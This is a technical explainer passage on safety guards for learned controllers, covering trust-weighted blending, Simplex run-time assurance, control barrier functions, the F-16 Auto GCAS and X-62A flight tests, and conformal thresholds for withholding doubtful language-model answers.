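3. The new weight is the smaller of $w'$ and $w_{t-1}-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed minimum fall.
4. If $w'$ isn't positive, or the old weight is no larger than $\alpha$, the weight drops to zero and stays there.

The weight stops falling only if the state is exactly on target. With $\alpha=0.01$ and fifty steps a second, the fallback has full control within two seconds.

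The candidate $w'$ is similar to the slope in a regression. At each step, the guard records how far the system departed from the linear model's prediction and how far the black box's action differed from the fallback's. $w'$ is high if the actions differ in the way these departures justify, and low or negative if the differences look unrelated to the departures or go the wrong way. The stability proof holds for any way of choosing $w'$, so a poor choice affects performance but not eventual stability.

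A perfect black box also loses control under this rule unless it reaches the target exactly before the weight runs out. This matters little for a single recovery, where most of the cost comes early, but it is a serious drawback for a machine that faces new disturbances all day.

### What the theorem promises

Li and colleagues write the true system as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+f_t(x_t,u_t),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are known and $f_t$ is an unknown nonlinear part that may vary over time. It must be zero at the target, and it can change by at most $L$ times any change in the state and action.

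The fallback is a *linear quadratic regulator*, the linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared actions when the linear model is exact. In that case, its error after $t$ steps is at most $C\rho^t$ times the initial error, with $\rho<1$. The theorem requires

$$L<\frac{1-\rho}{C(1+\|K\|)}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, $C=2$ and $\|K\|=4$, for instance, $L$ must be below 0.01, so the linear model has to be very accurate. The paper proves that the fallback is stable by itself under the same condition on $L$. The guard therefore depends on the fallback for its stability.

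Let $t_0$ be the step at which the weight reaches zero. From then on, up to a constant factor,

$$\|x_t\|\le \mu^{t_0}\,\gamma^{\,t-t_0}\,\|x_0\|,\qquad \gamma=\rho+CL(1+\|K\|)<1.$$

Before the fallback takes over, the error may grow by a factor of $\mu$ per step, where $\mu$ is larger for a worse black box. Afterwards, the error shrinks to $\gamma$ times its previous size at each step. If $\mu=1.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and the fallback takes over after 10 steps, the error may grow 58-fold and then need about 39 more steps to return to its original size. If the fallback takes over after 20 steps, the error may grow 3,300-fold.

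So the theorem guarantees recovery in the long run but doesn't keep the error small along the way. A real pole would hit the cart, or the cart would reach the end of its track, long before a 3,300-fold error had died out. Keeping a system within fixed limits at every moment requires an invariant set.

The cost guarantee is weaker still. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the black box's action is from the best action in hindsight, relative to the size of the state. If $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are small enough, then

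$$\frac{\mathrm{ALG}}{\mathrm{OPT}}\le(1-w_\infty)\,R+O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-k\varepsilon}\right)+O(L\|x_0\|),$$

where $w_\infty$ is the final weight and $R$ and $k$ are constants that depend on the known part of the system. The first term comes from the fallback, the second from the black box's errors, and the third from the nonlinear part.

Even for a perfect black box, this result bounds the competitive ratio by a constant but doesn't show that it equals 1. For a bad black box, there is no bound on cost, only a guarantee of eventual stability. Li and colleagues contrast this with linear systems under outside disturbances, where an earlier method has a bounded competitive ratio however wrong its forecasts are.

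### Tests on a cart and a charging station

For the cart and pole, Li and colleagues used four pre-trained networks from a public library. They gave the fallback a deliberately poor model that doubled the masses of the cart and pole, and they added a constant error to its force calculation. Each controller could only push left or right with a force of 10. If the two disagreed when the weight was 0.8, the cart received a push of 6 in the black box's direction.

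Two of the networks had lower costs than the fallback when the pole started nearly upright, but higher costs when it started at a larger angle. From large angles, two networks (trained with A2C and PPO) became unstable, while the guarded system brought the pole back to balance. However, the test replaced the minimum fall $\alpha$ with an upper limit of 0.2 so that the fallback wouldn't take over too quickly, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover this version because it relies on the minimum.

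The second test used records from a real garage for electric vehicles. The black box was a network trained on data from May to August 2019 to divide limited power among five chargers. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, most cars arrived in a concentrated peak. Afterwards, with more people working from home, arrivals spread more evenly over the day. The table shows average total rewards, which combine the energy delivered, the electricity bill and penalties for unfinished charging.

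| Test period | Network alone | Guarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,601.9 | 1,489.3 | −7% |
| February–May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 | +10% |
| May–August 2021 | 1,540.3 | 1,951.2 | +27% |

Before the pandemic, the guard's reward was 7% lower than the network's, though Li and colleagues describe the two as matching. That loss seems reasonable given the later gains. They don't report what reward the fallback would have received alone, so the fallback might have achieved some or all of those gains without the network.

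The network's own reward in 2021 was only 4% below its reward in late 2019. An operator who monitored that figure would have had little reason to suspect a problem, even though a much better result was possible.

The charging station also violates the theorem's assumption that the unknown part of the system is zero at the target, because new cars arrive whatever the controller does. So no proof supports the guard's good results there, which come from a single garage.

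### Guarding forecasts instead of actions

Because the weight never rises, a black box that performs badly for a while and then recovers cannot regain its influence. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) lets the weight rise again, but for a black box that forecasts disturbances instead of proposing actions. The controller averages the black box's forecasts with cautious default ones, such as "no disturbance". It uses the result to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again. Once the true disturbances are known, the guard moves the weight in the direction that would have reduced the forecast error.

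Forecasts are easier to guard than actions, as the linear case shows. The action there is $-Kx_t$ plus a correction based on the forecasts, and the weight multiplies only the correction. The feedback term stays in place at every weight, so the closed-loop matrix doesn't change. Forecasts of limited size can then push the state only a limited distance. (In general nonlinear systems, Li notes, a fixed weight may still fail to stabilise the system.)

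Li proved that, over long runs in which the unavoidable cost keeps growing, the competitive ratio approaches 1 with perfect forecasts and stays bounded with bad ones. For linear systems with quadratic costs, this bound is the best possible up to constant factors. The proof assumes that disturbances and forecasts stay within a known range, and that some action can always keep the system within its limits.

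In one simulation, a robot followed an unknown path for 200 steps. The forecasts were perfect except in the middle third, where Li corrupted them in two of every five steps. A controller that fully trusted the forecasts became unstable. The guard's weight quickly fell to nearly zero, and the guard had the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested, including one that ignored the forecasts. Li leaves open how to do the same when the black box proposes actions.

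### When the black box reveals its value estimates

Many reinforcement-learning systems choose an action by estimating the total future cost of each option. In *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) asked how much a guard gains from using these estimates as well as the chosen action. Their guard, PROP, sets a trust radius around the fallback's action and takes the action within that radius closest to the advice.

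If PROP receives only the action, it sets the radius to a fixed fraction $w$ of the distance between the advice and the fallback's action, which produces a fixed blend of the two. The instability described above can't occur, because the paper assumes that actions are bounded and that the fallback makes the effect of any one deviation fade. But the trade-off remains. With perfect advice, the bound on the extra cost is proportional to $1-w$, and with bad advice, the bound on the cost beyond the fallback's own is proportional to $w$. Li and colleagues proved that this rule can't do substantially better on both counts, but they don't rule out that a different action-only guard could.

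The estimates give PROP a way to detect errors as they happen. Suppose the black box estimates that the remaining cost is 100, and the next step costs 5. The new estimate should be 95. If it is 110, the *temporal-difference error* is $5+110-100=15$. PROP adds up these errors and shrinks the radius in proportion:

$$R_t=\max\Big\{0,\;\|\hat u_t-\bar u_t\|-\kappa\sum_{s\le t}\delta_s\Big\},$$

where $\delta_s$ is the error at step $s$ and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the guard reacts. If the advice is 10 units from the fallback's action and $\kappa=0.2$, a total error of 15 reduces the radius to 7, and a total of 50 reduces it to zero. Errors in the other direction are negative and offset positive ones. An early run of good surprises can therefore delay the guard's reaction, much as an early lead did for the cache that compared running totals.

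According to the paper's main theorem, PROP with value estimates achieves the best possible expected cost when the estimates are exact. When the estimates are wrong, the ratio of its expected cost to the best possible one exceeds the fallback's bound by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. This would remove the trade-off almost entirely.

However, the second half of the theorem appears to need another condition. Suppose the fallback's action costs 1 per step and the black box's costs 2. The black box correctly estimates the cost of its own action but wrongly estimates that the fallback's would cost more. PROP can check estimates only for actions that are taken, so it never detects this mistake. The error is always zero, and PROP follows the black box forever, at twice the fallback's cost.

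Li and colleagues tested PROP on a simulated robot that had to track a rose-shaped path. The learned controller alone never settled during training. The average reward was highest at intermediate levels of reaction, where it exceeded that of both the learned controller and the fallback. In another test, the disturbances reversed direction after 700 of 1,000 training episodes. With a suitable setting, the guarded system soon recovered its earlier performance.

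### Building stability into the learned part

All these guards can be used with any network. Other recent work restricts the learned part so that it can't destabilise the system. *React to Surprises* (2025) starts from a stable base controller and adds a network that responds to the differences between predicted and actual measurements. This design keeps the whole system stable however training goes.

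In the same experiments, training ordinary networks often produced unstable policies, even after the networks seemed to have converged. Networks with memory also became unstable when they ran for longer than their training episodes. A black box can therefore pass every test of a certain length and still fail when it runs for longer.

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) similarly adds a network to a conventional flight controller while preserving the controller's stability guarantee. Both methods require control over the network's design.

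Blending is safe when one stability proof covers every possible mixture. Traffic engineers use max-pressure control, which gives green lights to the streams with the longest queues relative to the queues on the roads they are about to enter. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned policy sets the proportions in a blend of several versions of this rule. Queues remain stable for any sequence of proportions, as long as demand is within the network's capacity and the policy uses no information from the future. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the policy without a new proof.

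Engineers can also search for a Lyapunov function after a network has been trained. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) builds one from the policy's value estimates and a correction that a second network learns. This function may rise at some steps, just as the size of the error under controller 1 in the example above can grow fourfold before dropping to zero. The method certified policies on standard simulated benchmarks. If the search fails, the policy may still be stable, but the operator has no proof and still needs a guard.

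## Aircraft and cars: a learned pilot with a simple controller as backup

An aircraft near the ground has to stay within its limits at every moment, so eventual stability isn't enough. The usual solution is to let the learned controller fly only while a simpler controller could still take over safely, and to switch to the simpler one just before that stops being possible.

Testing alone can't provide the same assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites the civil aviation standard for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a neural network for that long before approving it, and the testing would have to start again after every update. With a guard of this kind, engineers verify the guard and the backup once and can then replace the learned part as often as they like.

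### Simplex: simple software in charge of complex software

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 article, and *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, and they also have a much faster one that is too complicated to verify. The guard lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and it sets a time limit. It then checks the order in one pass through the list. If the items are out of order or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, no matter how the fast program works.

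Flight control is harder to guard because there is often no way to tell whether a particular command is correct. Sha's *Simplex* design instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable after the command, which is easier to test. If it could, the design gives the command the "benefit of doubt" and allows it; otherwise the simple controller takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle. For the guarantee to hold, the simple controller must work correctly and run on time, and faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it.

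### Simulating the backup before each action

Engineers now use the broader term *run-time assurance* for guards like this. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no limit now from the smaller set in which the system can also avoid breaking one later. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time. The guard has to keep the car in the smaller set.

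At each time step, a simulation-based filter works as follows:

1. It predicts the state after the proposed action.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup controller for a fixed period.
3. It accepts the action if the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a known invariant set. Otherwise, it uses the backup's action.

Suppose a car can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared and brake at 8, and the filter checks its actions ten times a second. The backup is full braking, and the invariant set contains every state in which the car is stopped short of the wall. From speed $v$, the car needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop. It is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 27.5 metres from the wall.

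| Proposed action | Distance covered in 0.1 s | New speed | Braking distance from there | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2.0 m | 20.4 m/s | 26.0 m | 28.0 m | Filter brakes fully instead |
| Hold speed | 2.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 25.0 m | 27.0 m | Filter accepts |
| Brake at half strength | 2.0 m | 19.6 m/s | 24.0 m | 26.0 m | Filter accepts |

When the black box commands acceleration, the filter only checks that a safe stop will still be possible after the next tenth of a second. The check doesn't depend on why the black box issued the command or whether it would have braked a moment later.

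The proof goes one step at a time. The car has to start in a state from which it can stop safely. If the filter accepts an action, the simulation has already found a safe stop from the next state. If the filter rejects the action, the car brakes along a path already shown to be safe. Either way, the car can still stop safely at the next step. This holds for any sequence of acceptances and rejections. The rapid switching that made two stable controllers fail together in the previous section therefore can't make the car hit the wall, though it can still wear out the brakes and jolt the passengers.

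An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its invariant set might be a circle it can fly repeatedly in clear airspace. For a spacecraft, it might be a set of orbits that stay clear of another craft.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that even the backup can be a black box. If a planning program fails to find a new escape route, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed the check. The backup therefore only has to suggest routes, which the simulation then checks.

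One formula describes the car's whole safe set: at distance $d$, the speed must be at most $\sqrt{16d}$. Complicated machines rarely have such a formula. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the standard way of computing the set in advance doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. Simulation avoids this limit because it checks only one state at a time. However, small errors in the model build up over a long simulated path, and checking only separate points along the path can miss a violation between them.

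### Changing the action as little as possible

When the black box in the example asks to accelerate, a Simplex filter brakes fully even though holding the speed would be safe. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. This is a quantity $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, $h=d-v^2/16$ works, which is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully now. If $\hat u$ is the proposed acceleration, the filter chooses the acceleration $u$ that solves

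$$\min_u\;(u-\hat u)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h.$$

The condition makes $h$ fall more slowly as it nears zero, so $h$ never becomes negative. With $\alpha=1$ per second, 10 metres of spare distance can shrink at no more than 10 metres per second. For this car, the condition becomes $u\le 8(\alpha h/v-1)$. The table shows what each filter does if the black box outputs an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared when the speed is 20 metres per second.

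| Distance to wall | Spare distance $h$ | Simplex filter | Barrier filter, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | accelerate at 4 | accelerate at 4 |
| 45 m | 20 m | accelerate at 4 | hold speed |
| 35 m | 10 m | accelerate at 4 | brake at 4 |
| 27.5 m | 2.5 m | brake at 8 | brake at 7 |
| 25 m | 0 m | brake at 8 | brake at 8 |

The barrier filter is smoother, but it intervenes sooner. A larger $\alpha$ delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With $\alpha=4$, the car can still accelerate at 35 metres, but at 27.5 metres it brakes at 4. Hobbs and colleagues also found barrier filters slightly more cautious than Simplex filters in simulations of a similar vehicle.

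In its basic form, the barrier filter needs no backup controller, but it does need a suitable $h$, and finding one is usually the hard part. The action must also affect $h$ immediately, so the distance to the wall wouldn't work on its own, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) gets around this with a chain of extra constraints. The paper's software calculates the derivatives automatically.

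The Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots, runs programs that anyone can submit over the internet. The staff don't inspect the programs for safety. Instead, a barrier filter treats each program as a black box and changes its commands just enough to prevent collisions.

Researchers in reinforcement learning often use a *shield*, which blocks any action that isn't on a list of permitted actions. According to Oh and colleagues, a shield relies on a simplified description of the world with a finite number of states, while a safety filter works directly on the original state, which is often continuous. For each simplified state, engineers can list in advance the actions that leave a way to avoid failure.

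In a simplified example, a car moves along a row of squares. Each turn, it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. A list gives the permitted actions, which are those that leave the car enough room to stop. At speed 2 with three free squares ahead, the car may slow down or hold its speed, since holding takes two squares and then one more as it slows. It may not speed up to 3, because it would then need six squares to stop. With two free squares, it may only slow down. Looking up the list takes almost no time, but the guarantee depends on how closely the squares match the real road.

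A simpler approach is to penalise unsafe actions during training. Hobbs and colleagues note that these penalties are hard to balance against the task's other rewards and don't guarantee safety once the system is in use.

### A guard that took control from human pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the unverified controller is a human pilot. Flying into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot became disoriented or lost consciousness in a hard turn.

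Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how the system works. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation give the aircraft's position, and the system builds a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. If that path would hit the profile, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. The system is a Simplex filter with one fixed backup manoeuvre.

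Engineers had already tried six warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and early warnings annoyed pilots so much that they ignored them or switched the systems off.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a training flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the cockpit warning sounded and the instructor radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

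The system acts at the last moment so that pilots will leave it on. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at many angles and speeds and began a recovery when they became uncomfortable. Engineers compared these moments with the last point at which a recovery would just clear the ground. They concluded that the system wouldn't bother an alert pilot if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before that point. According to Burns, they designed it to act between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds before. In the student's dive, which averaged more than 900 feet per second, a recovery one second earlier would have started about 900 feet higher.

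The design requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. This order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so. Pilots can also override a recovery or choose smaller safety margins for low flying.

Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credits it on its *Auto GCAS* page with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An earlier count from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory, was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. These counts omit any crashes the system failed to prevent, so the accident rate would be a better measure. Kevin Price, an aircraft expert at the laboratory, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that had it at the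 time.

If the position data is wrong, or an obstacle is missing from the map, this guard may calculate that a path is safe when it isn't. Faulty navigation data could even make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The requirements therefore forbid a recovery when a supporting system has failed, which leaves the pilot without protection. They also forbid a recovery during landing, during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly.

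Auto GCAS doesn't consider other aircraft, so pulling up could cause a mid-air collision. These collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses. A separate system avoids them by choosing among nine manoeuvres, and a combined system checks that avoiding the ground doesn't cause a mid-air collision, or vice versa. AFRL had tested the combined system successfully by 2017, but according to AFRL's account, fielding it still depended on a suitable data link between aircraft.

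When a guard enforces several limits, those limits can conflict. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles the most urgent danger first, so it might steer the aircraft into forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground. If no action satisfies every limit, someone has to decide in advance which limit the aircraft may break.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new control software. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the US defence research agency, installed machine-learned pilots in it. The aircraft already had a guard from the late 1990s. The Air Current, an aviation publication, reports that this guard monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a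 human safety pilot.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the learned pilots "completely unproven robots" but said that no test carried more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight. He also said that after a limit trips, things still seem to be going badly for a moment before they slowly improve, so the limits have to leave enough room for the recovery.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights, including dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in about 1.1 seconds. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

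This record is better evidence that the guarded aircraft is safe than that the learned pilot is. Kohler doesn't say how often the automatic trips, which were separate from the safety switch, took control. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, so the flights didn't all test the same pilot. Even 21 identical flights without a dangerous error would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a dangerous error on up to 13% of flights. The flights do show that a team can test an unproven pilot in a real aircraft while relying on a guard it already trusts.

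Tests continued in 2026. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, in which AI agents used an infrared sensor to steer towards airborne targets. The target was a T-38 jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes two test programmes in which the aircraft followed AI commands within limits set by the user.

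In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had begun flying an F-16 from a group of converted aircraft, with a human supervising. This takes learned pilots beyond a single specialised aircraft. The X-62A's safety record doesn't automatically carry over, because a different aircraft needs its own evidence that its limits and backup both work.

### Cars with two driving systems

Some car makers are adopting a similar design. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software as a "dual-stack" system. One part is an end-to-end learned model that turns camera images and other sensor data into driving decisions. The other part, which NVIDIA says is safety-certified, is a classical system with separate modules for perception and planning. The software debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and NVIDIA announced a US production launch for 2026.

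NVIDIA calls the CLA's driving mode "Level 2++". At Level 2, a human driver must supervise the car at all times, so the human is the final backup, as in the X-62A.

These claims come from NVIDIA itself. Its description includes no independent measurement, and it doesn't give the exact rule for choosing between the two systems or how often the classical one overrides the AI. NVIDIA also says that features such as emergency braking meet the 2026 five-star requirements of NCAP, the independent programmes that crash-test and rate new cars. Such a rating would cover how the car responds in set test situations. An independently measured crash rate would combine the effects of both systems and the human driver. To measure what the classical system adds, someone would have to count its interventions and check how many prevented an accident.

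Certifying the classical system also doesn't prove that the whole car stays in an invariant set. Being stationary is safe in front of a wall but may not be in the fast lane of a motorway. Any proof has to assume something about how suddenly other drivers might brake or turn. If the learned driver and the classical system rely on the same sensors, a blocked or dazzled camera could mislead both.

### What the filter costs in performance

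Engineers have long suspected that safety filters limit how well learned controllers perform. If a controller learns without the filter, it may keep attempting an action that the filter rejects, so the system oscillates between the controller and the filter. The network that scheduled power generation had a related problem when it learned without its guard.

Oh and colleagues proved that the right filter has no long-run cost if the learner trains with it. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. An action is safe in state $s$ if every state that could follow it is in $\Omega^*$. A *perfect* filter $\phi$ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged:

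$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

With the filter in place, the learner can take any safe action by proposing it, and it can never take an unsafe one. It therefore has the same choices as a controller that always acts safely, and those choices lead to the same states and rewards. This makes the best achievable long-run reward the same for both, so a learner that comes within some small amount of the best reward under the filter is also within that amount of the best safe controller's long-run reward.

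The theorem also guarantees that the system stays safe throughout training, and that a learning method that converges without the filter still converges with it. The learning method needs no information about the filter.

The conditions are demanding, though. Every training run must start in $\Omega^*$, rewards must be bounded, and the system's behaviour and the filter can't change over time. The same filter must stay in place after training. Above all, the filter must be perfect, because blocking even one safe action may remove the best option. $\Omega^*$ must also contain at least one state, and it may be empty if the model allows disturbances of any size, such as arbitrarily strong gusts of wind.

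The comparison is with the best *safe* controller. By design, the filter blocks risks even when taking them would give a higher average reward. The theorem also doesn't cover how long training takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without touching pillars or crossing a wall and, in a second task, drive quickly around a circle inside the walls. They used two filters, both with a learned backup controller. One relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the backup and checked that it could bring the robot to a stop. For comparison, they also trained a standard method that limits the expected number of violations, and the same learning algorithm with no filter.

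The simulation-based filter had no safety violations in any of five training runs on either task. The network-based filter had some, because its estimates weren't exact, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Both filtered learners ended with rewards at least as high as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the learner with the simulation-based filter also improved much faster, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

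The results support the theorem, but they all come from simulation, where a filter can make its predictions with the same physics the simulator uses. A real aircraft or car will always differ somewhat from the filter's model of it.

### When the model is too cautious or wrong

To see the effect of a wrong model, suppose the car is travelling towards the wall at 20 metres per second and the filter begins full braking at the last point that is safe according to its model.

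| Braking in the model | Actual braking | Braking begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 25 m from the wall | Stops just in time |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 50 m from the wall | Brakes 25 m too early |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 25 m from the wall | Hits the wall at 14 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 25 m from the wall | Hits the wall at 17 m/s |

In the last row, which might be an icy road, the filter follows its rule correctly, but the car still hits the wall at 62 km/h because it has less grip than the proof, though correct, assumed.

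Hobbs and colleagues recommend modelling a range of possible disturbances. The filter accepts an action only if the backup works for every disturbance in the range. If braking could be anywhere from 6 to 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres to be sure of stopping. A possible error of one metre in the measured distance and a delay of a tenth of a second add 3 metres. The car must therefore start braking about 36 metres from the wall, although 25 would be enough on a good road with perfect sensors.

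The theorem doesn't remove this performance loss. With a filter that is perfect for the whole range of road conditions, a learner can match the best controller that is safe in all of them. But on a dry road, the learner will still be slower than a controller that only has to be safe on dry roads. This kind of uncertainty about conditions probably causes most of the performance loss from a good safety filter.

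Better measurements can make the filter less cautious. If the car can tell that the road is dry, it can plan for a narrower range of conditions and brake later. Oh and colleagues describe earlier methods that estimate the size of the disturbances from data and make the filter less cautious as they learn. Such methods generally guarantee safety only with high probability, because the data might not include the worst conditions the vehicle will meet.

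## Language model answers: filters with a statistical guarantee

A car's safety filter can calculate a braking distance before it accepts a command, but no comparable check exists for a paragraph of text. If a language model gives a wrong answer about a drug's side effects, no instrument detects the error, and the user may discover it weeks later or never. There is also usually no simpler program that answers the same questions less well but with known quality, as LRU does for a cache. A guard for free text therefore has to say less, by withholding the answer (*abstaining*), removing the doubtful claims, or passing the question to a person.

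An empty answer contains no false statements but is useless, so any test of these guards has to measure how much they withhold as well as how often they let an error through.

The guard usually relies on a score that tends to be higher for correct answers, because a program can check answers directly only in special cases, such as formal proofs. One common score is how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Statistical methods can use even a rough score like this to bound how often errors occur.

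### Setting the threshold

The guard releases an answer if its score is at least $\lambda$. As before, a smaller $\lambda$ means more trust in the black box. The user chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ rather than $\lambda$ itself, and past cases determine the threshold.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave the standard rule. (This is a different Angelopoulos from the one who studied search with hints.) It needs a *calibration set* of $n$ past questions, with the model's answers and a label for each answer, right or wrong. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and the guard would release it at threshold $\lambda$, and 0 otherwise. The guard uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

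$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the new answer being wrong. With 199 calibration answers and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 9 errors, because $(9+1)/200$ is exactly 5%. Suppose the counts are as follows:

| Threshold | Released, out of 199 | Released and wrong | (Errors + 1) / 200 | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
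| 0.9 | 90 | 3 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 6 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 9 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.6 | 170 | 14 | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Of these four thresholds, the guard uses 0.7. With fewer than 19 calibration answers, no threshold could meet a 5% target even with zero errors, so the guard would release nothing.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the new answer has been labelled too, making 200 labelled answers in total. Let $\lambda'$ be the lowest threshold at which at most 10 of the 200 are both released and wrong. If the data are exchangeable, the new answer is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that it is released and wrong at $\lambda'$ is at most 5%. The real threshold releases at most 9 wrong answers among the other 199, and the new answer can add only one, so the real threshold is at least as strict as $\lambda'$. A stricter threshold never releases additional wrong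 answers, so the chance of releasing a wrong new answer at the real threshold is also at most 5%.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or on how good the score is. A poor score only means that the guard has to withhold more answers.

The loss can take values other than 0 and 1, so it can give more weight to a dangerous error than to a trivial one. It must have an upper limit and never increase when the guard becomes stricter. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average loss over only the worst outcomes, under the same conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses calibration to limit how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one.

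### The error rate among released answers

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the guard declines to answer. In the example, 6% of the released answers are wrong. A guard that released only a fifth of its answers could meet the same target even if a quarter of the released answers were wrong. Users see only the released answers, so they usually care about the error rate among those.

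The error rate among released answers is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. If the guard withholds one more correct answer, the remaining errors make up a larger share of what it releases, and the last step of the proof fails.

A natural rule is to choose the lowest threshold at which the number of errors plus one, divided by the number of released answers, is at most $\alpha$. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to this rule. The problem also appears in a simple case where the score is useless and 10% of answers are wrong at every score. No threshold can meet a 5% target, so the guard should never answer. But in about 12% of calibration sets, the 20 highest-scoring answers all happen to be correct, so the rule releases answers,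 10% of which are wrong.

Wang and colleagues' fix starts from a threshold found to be safe, with some margin, on separate data, and lets the guard relax it only slightly. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the starting threshold accepts 40% of answers, of which 5% are wrong. With 999 calibration answers, the less cautious of their two conditions lets the guard move the threshold past at most 20 of them. The method is safe, but it gains little when the margin is small.

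*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. Lin and Dong tested two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With a target error rate of 15%, the average error rate among released answers was 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The filter released answers to 46.2% of the CoQA questions and 58.7% of the MedMCQA questions.

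Another approach is to choose a threshold that, with high confidence, keeps the error rate within a target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and uses the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target.

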